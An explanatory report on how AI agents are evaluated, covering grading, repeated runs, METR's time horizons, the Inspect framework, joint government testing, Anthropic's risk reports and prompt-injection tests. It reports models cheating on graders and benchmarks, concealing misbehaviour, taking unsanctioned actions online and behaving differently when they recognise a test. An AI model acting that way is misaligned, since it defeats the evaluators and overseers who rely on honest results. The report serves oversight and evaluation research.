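# How leading AI developers evaluate agents internally, and how far the practice has spread

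## What it means to evaluate an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or other software. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours and with little supervision. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer customers and do research. Evaluating an agent means giving it a task, letting it work, and applying a rule to decide how well it did. The developers of the strongest models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, use these tests to decide whether a new model works well enough to sell and is safe enough to release. Firms that buy those models or build products on them have their own reasons to test.

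Evaluating an agent takes more work than testing a chatbot, where the evaluator sends a question and marks the answer. An agent changes things, so its closing message is weak evidence of what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic's engineers published in January 2026, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The evaluator has to check whether the reservation exists in the database. Errors also compound, since each step builds on the one before. An agent with tools can also take a route that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" an airline-booking problem because it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the test allowed for.

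### One task from start to finish

The same guide describes a small coding task that shows all the parts. The agent has to fix a fault in a program's login code that lets anyone in if they leave the password field empty.

The evaluator first builds an environment, in this case a sealed-off computer that holds a copy of the code. The agent gets tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software that connects the model to those tools. It gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Each attempt is called a run, or trial, and should start from a clean copy of the environment. The evaluation software saves a transcript of each run, including the actions, the tool results and any reasoning the model wrote down.

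A grader then determines whether the run succeeded. Part of the grader is ordinary code, with two tests to check that the login now rejects an empty password and a missing one, and another check for the blocked attempt in the security log. A second language model scores the quality of the repair against a written rubric. The example also checks that the agent read the login files, edited something and ran the tests, though Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed order of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Most real coding evaluations use only the tests and the rubric.

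Coding agents are easy to evaluate because software either passes its tests or doesn't. For an agent that handles refunds, the evaluator needs another model to play the frustrated customer. Code can confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and closed the ticket, but a model or a person has to judge whether it explained itself clearly. Models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and people have to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of runs.

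Any of these parts can be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the test was fixed and the model was moved to a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Faults can also inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, leftover version history let Claude look up what earlier runs had done. The main remedy is to read transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can lower a score without revealing much about ability.

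### Why one run is not enough

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. Outcomes varied between runs even though the researchers turned off randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the developer allowed it.

Evaluators have two standard ways of summarising repeated runs. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. Take an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs, and assume that the runs are independent. Its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight is

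0.9^8 ≈ 0.43,

or 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%. A programmer who can throw away seven bad drafts will care about the larger number, and a customer who expects a correct refund every time will care about the smaller one. To get eight out of eight nine times in ten, the agent would need to succeed in about 98.7% of single runs.

An average of 90% can also describe two quite different agents. Suppose that agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Over eight runs of each task, A succeeds every time on 43% of tasks and B on 90%. B is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. B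 scores 1, A scores 0.64, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard tests that many models take), one covering web research and file handling and the other simulated customer service. Consistency remained low across all the models despite two years of rising accuracy. A single run of each task cannot reveal this inconsistency. Yet researchers too often report a success rate from one run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study that used ten runs on each of 500 tasks.

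Rare failures need far more runs than that. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without once deleting a file it should have left alone. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

just under 5%. So at 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1%, and cannot rule out anything lower. (As a shortcut, divide 3 by the number of clean runs.) An agent that handles 100,000 requests a day could, on this evidence, still delete the wrong file nearly a thousand times a day. Getting the bound down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

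The calculation favors the agent because it assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not if leftover files or a memory limit affect many of them at once. It also assumes that the test resembles real use, but an attacker does not choose requests at random.

A rare failure can go unseen if an agent is tested only a few times. AISI reports that in July 2026 its staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In a comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts per task. If every model misbehaved at the same rate, five attempts at the July challenge would have shown no such action about 65% of the time.

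### What the tests are for

Developers evaluate agents for four different purposes, and a company can pursue one of them thoroughly and another not at all.

| Purpose | Question | Decision it informs | Main stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | Does the agent finish the job, and do so every time? | Ship, change or roll back a product | Training, release, monitoring in use |
| Dangerous capability | Could it help to make a weapon, break into systems or automate AI research? | Which safeguards to require, and whether to release at all | Training, internal deployment, release |
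| Unwanted behaviour | Does it deceive, cheat or overstep its instructions when nobody asked it to? | Whether to retrain, and how much freedom to allow | Training, internal deployment, release, monitoring in use |
| Resistance to attack | Can an outsider turn it against its user? | Which filters and permissions to put around it | Release, monitoring in use |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives an example of reliability from the model's launch in September 2026. Asked to cut loading times across a web application, the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. That is a good result, but with one failure in 40, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

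Dangerous-capability tests, unlike product tests, help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's safety framework, a published policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger required safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons but not of novel ones. It therefore released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as a predecessor, Claude Fable 5. An error in these tests could leave a model with weaker safeguards than it needs, which is more serious than losing some customers over a failed product test.

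Behaviour is distinct from capability, because a model may be able to do harm but never try. Anthropic tests behaviour mainly with an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios and looks for misconduct. Tests of attack resistance measure how well an agent withstands deliberate attempts to misdirect it. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. On every prompt-injection test Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better.

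The stage at which an agent is evaluated matters as much as the purpose. During training and development, teams rerun tasks that earlier versions could do, to check whether a change has broken anything. Developers often deploy a model internally, to their own staff, before releasing it, so their own systems are exposed to it first. While monitoring internal use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI found incidents that included concealment of misbehaviour, and shared them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. After release, monitoring catches problems that the tests missed, but only once users have encountered them.

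El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that results at these points should directly determine whether an agent is approved, rolled back or granted autonomy. The standard an agent must meet should then depend on the decision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

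### How a score can mislead

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability. Too little effort makes the model look weaker than it is, and this error is most serious when a developer wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. When AISI measures cyber ability, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this "understates what frontier models can do". Safety training can also hide a model's ability. If a model refuses to plan a covert influence campaign, evaluators learn little about whether it could run one, so Anthropic gave that test to a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training.

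A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Saturation is a bigger problem for safety arguments. A developer can use a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a near-perfect score removes that evidence and gives little idea of what harder tasks the model could complete. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed this uncertainty to a nearly saturated set of tasks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November,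 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. The agent in the login example might rewrite the two tests so that they always pass. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that being able to run code gives agents many new ways to do this. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs and found solution contamination, in which an agent gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming.

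AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. When the researchers asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning didn't reliably mention it, so an evaluator can't rely on the agent's own account. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed cases.

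Cheating can leave a test with no usable result. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The low figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while the high figure includes work it did not do. METR considered none of the three robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge what the model could do.

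Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, is harder to correct for. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question itself draws their attention to whether they are seeing a test.

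The resulting bias can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model may behave well because it treats the situation as a test, or badly because it treats it as a simulation without consequences. It may deliberately underperform. It may also use information about the test to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

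Evaluators can know how often a model recognises a test without knowing how far to discount the result. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded from internal readouts that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate readers cannot tell whether to discount the model's good conduct slightly or heavily. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

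### Carried out, disclosed, checked

How far a practice has spread is a separate question from how well it works. Evidence of its spread comes at three levels: a company may run an evaluation, it may disclose the evaluation in a system card, policy or blog post, or an outsider may have checked it by running tests or inspecting records. A company can test thoroughly and publish nothing, so a lack of published results does not show that it has no tests. A disclosure is the company's own account, and sometimes it comes second-hand. For example, Anthropic's guide reports that the video-editing company Descript regularly runs separate test suites for quality and for regressions.

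An outside evaluation covers only what the evaluator examined. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight".

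A claim can also pass an outside check without all the evidence being made public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential evidence and freely published their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can see METR's judgement but only part of the evidence behind it.

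## METR's time horizon and the Inspect software as shared measures

Developers write many of their own agent tests, which makes results from different companies hard to compare. METR's time horizon compares models from any company by the length of the tasks they can complete. Inspect, a free software framework from the UK's AISI, gives evaluators a common way to build and run tests. It doesn't include a common scale for comparing models, and companies can use Inspect and the time horizon separately.

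### From human times to a horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.

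Agents then attempt each of the same tasks in six independent runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page of results. Before these runs, METR chooses a scaffold for the model by testing it on a small, separate set of tasks, and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

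The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. Let t be the length of a task in human time and h the agent's 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success, which in doublings of task length comes to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t))).

The slope s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and s that make the observed results most likely. Closely related tasks each get less weight, so that twenty variants of one problem do not count as twenty separate problems.

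Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the agent's chance of completing it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

log₂(h/t) = ln(4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.3.

The 80% horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about five minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

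Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. An agent's chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length, so it does not have a 50% chance on every 16-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

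### New tasks and new estimates

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, kept the method but added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily exploit the grader.

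| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about 20%, mostly because of the new tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, as it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The added long tasks reduced the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

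The next models soon became hard to measure with the new task set as well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's analysis the following month showed that the data only loosely supported that figure. In one check, METR altered the results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because the original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% mark further out. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

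Another check excluded the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the set. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI-research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

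The November 2026 update therefore added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The new doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two recent ones that METR published in January, so it does not by itself show that progress sped up during 2026.

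It would also be wrong to treat the 27-hour estimate as a continuation of the earlier ones. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached roughly 70 hours by late November, rather than 27. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for agents than old tasks of the same length. If the true figure in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the same calculation gives roughly 30 hours. Most of METR's checks in March also pointed to a lower figure.

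Some press reports gave these figures inaccurately. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months. Faisal also reported that recent models could finish tasks that take about a work week. A horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half working days, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

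### Why measurement is getting harder

Long tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. At the November rate of growth, a 27-hour horizon would pass 32 hours in less than a month. METR has so far relied mostly on estimates of how long people take. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as were those for 26 of the 31 long tasks in January.

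Cheating, which left METR without a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, is a separate problem.

Automatic grading is the other difficulty, because work that a program can check may not represent the work that matters. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at such work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But METR still has too few tasks of this kind to fit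 a trend with any confidence.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. One problem is that measurements of human time are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths assigned to the longest tasks are probably too high on average, because some tasks are in that group only because their length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any effect between no change and a 60% reduction.

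Other corrections raise the estimated horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

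Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and has asked METR for the data.

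Even with better timing, two tasks that take a person equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and the relation between time and difficulty may change with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens the case for reading each doubling on the chart as an equal step in ability. It matters less for comparisons between models released at about the same time, since they face the same tasks.

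### Can software tasks stand for other work?

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and neither the agent nor the human tester needs to know a company's history or ask a colleague anything. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, and says someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

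In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three measures that draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. It cautions that the same acceleration may not have occurred on tasks without such checks.

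Evidence from actual work supports the objection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

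Those ratios are less exact than they look. Naam inferred the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, instead of using METR measurements of the same models. Some of the requests employees give an agent may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. But even if either figure were a few times too high or too low, a large gap would remain. METR's earlier work supports this conclusion, since agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result and not just whether it passed the tests. The horizon is good evidence about self-contained technical work with a checkable result, but an employer who uses it to estimate how much of an ordinary job an agent can do will be much too optimistic.

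### What Inspect standardises

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in 2024. A tester writes an evaluation in Python, supplying a set of problems, an agent to attempt them and a scorer to grade the results. Inspect connects to models from different companies through one interface, runs the agent's commands in a sealed-off environment, repeats attempts, enforces limits on time and tokens, and saves every transcript in the same format. Another team can then rerun the evaluation on a new model or read the logs without learning a different system.

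A tester using Inspect still chooses the tasks, the agent's instructions and tools, the limits, the number of attempts and what counts as success, so two companies that both use it can get scores that aren't comparable.

METR's move to Inspect gives some idea of how much the software used to run evaluations affects their results. Until Time Horizon 1.1, METR ran its tests on Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023. Before switching, it ran five models on the original tasks under both systems. The horizon for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. These differences are well within the uncertainty intervals. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the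 scaffold and its prompts. On the new tasks the gap almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. Changing the tasks affected the published estimates more than changing the software did.

### What governments learned from testing agents together

An international network of government AI testers has tried to find out which of these choices matter most. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third round of joint tests, which was the first to focus on agents and had participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The participants aimed to study methods more than to rank models, so the report does not name the models.

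Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. In English the agents passed about 40% of the time. The best results in any language were about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. An earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had pass rates of up to about 99%, but it used different models and topics.

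The two model judges' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so a safety score based on a model judge alone could be too high. The participants also recommend recording the agent's reasoning, since an agent may reason towards a harmful action and then fail to carry it out. A grader that looked only at the outcome would count that run as safe.

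The UK led a second strand, on cybersecurity, in which testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two public benchmarks. They began from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Raising output randomness lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, partly because one model stopped early and the other made little use of the additional tokens. A stronger model might benefit more from the higher limit.

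Transcripts also showed that the models had run into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. The participants advise testers to try different settings on a few representative tasks first, set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and check that an agent can complete every task. Testers who use the same software still have to do this themselves.

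### Who uses the shared measures

METR's use of Inspect is well documented. METR calls the framework "widely-adopted", but that does not establish that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI runs its internal tests on it. It is unclear whether even the joint exercise used Inspect, since AISI names the benchmarks and the statistical software in its account but not the framework that ran the agents.

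Time horizons are much more visible, but a model's place on METR's chart doesn't show how its developer evaluates agents, because METR can test a public model without the developer adopting the measure. METR also skips some releases. In May 2026, its list of models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a 2025 letter in which Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case for AI's importance. This is only a mention by one engineer, not a statement of company policy. OpenAI, by contrast, has used METR's tasks as a reference point for its own data. In a blog post of November 18, 2026, it compared its models' performance on METR's original tasks with their performance on tasks from its own employees. It reported that the models did worse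 on the employees' tasks, a result that showed the limits of METR's benchmark.

Anthropic includes METR's findings in its system cards, but the time horizon is not the main evidence there. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one AI-research task, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR had also used that task to assess Opus 5.5. None of these uses ties a required safeguard to a particular time horizon.

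## Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Anthropic ties its safeguards to descriptions of what a model could do, and its staff use many kinds of evidence to judge whether a model fits them. Version 3.4 of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and was still the latest in early November. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by a misaligned model (a model whose aims differ from what its developer intended), and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

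### The thresholds for autonomy and AI research

A model reaches the sabotage threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately capable of pursuing goals on its own and hiding what it does. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the risk of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

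For research, either of two conditions is enough. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities advance twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

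Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

Crossing a threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. Before version 3.0 of the policy came out in February 2026, the company was committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now makes narrower promises for itself and publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. For automated research, its promises include logging all critical AI-development activity and having AI search the logs for problems. Only in certain situations, such as when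 it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, has it committed to delaying development until it meets something like the industry standard.

### Who decides, and where the reasoning appears

Anthropic's experts draft the risk assessment, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterward, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

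Anthropic publishes its evidence in two kinds of document.

| | System card | Risk report |
|---|---|---|
| When | With a new model | Every three to six months |
| Models | One model, sometimes in two versions | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports |
| Main content | Test results and safeguards | The risk left after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify it |
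| Past decisions | Comparison with earlier models | Changes and lapses in safeguards since the last report |

The last row can matter as much as any test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the second of these reports, describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A new model's test scores would not have exposed that gap. The post also describes how Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

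A risk report can also cover a model that never gets a system card because Anthropic doesn't release it. If Anthropic concludes that such a model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than anything it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The company may be using the model internally during that time.

Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the research threshold and also redacts so much that readers cannot judge the risk. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the policy therefore does not require anyone outside the company to check that decision. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request a review since April. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so METR's two reviews of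 the report seem to have gone beyond what the policy required.

### Automated behaviour audits

The overall score in Anthropic's automated audit combines misconduct by the model, such as deception, with its willingness to help users misuse it. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It expected similar behaviour from Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

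Comparisons like this help catch a new model that behaves worse than the last one, and they save work. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. But a mistake in assessing Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

Even thousands of simulated scenarios cannot establish that serious misconduct is extremely rare. By the shortcut given earlier, a model that showed no misconduct in 3,000 scenarios could still misbehave once in every 1,000, and a model that works across a whole company has far more than 1,000 opportunities to do so. The result is also harder to interpret when the model recognises the test, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often seemed to.

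Readers also need to know whether a score describes a model with or without its safeguards. Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, and did the same with the 5.2 models. The benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* generally show the model with its safeguards on, as a customer would use it, but cybersecurity evaluations normally run without safeguards to measure what the model itself can do.

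### Prompt-injection tests and the number of attempts

To test a browser agent for prompt injection, an evaluator gives it an ordinary job, such as summarising the reviews on a shopping site, and plants a hostile instruction in one of the reviews. The instruction might tell the agent to send the customer's home address to a stranger. The evaluator then runs the agent and checks whether the address reached the stranger. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so the instruction could be in an email or a document, and the agent could do damage in any open program. The evaluator also has to check that the agent still finishes the legitimate job, since an agent that refuses to read anything would resist every attack.

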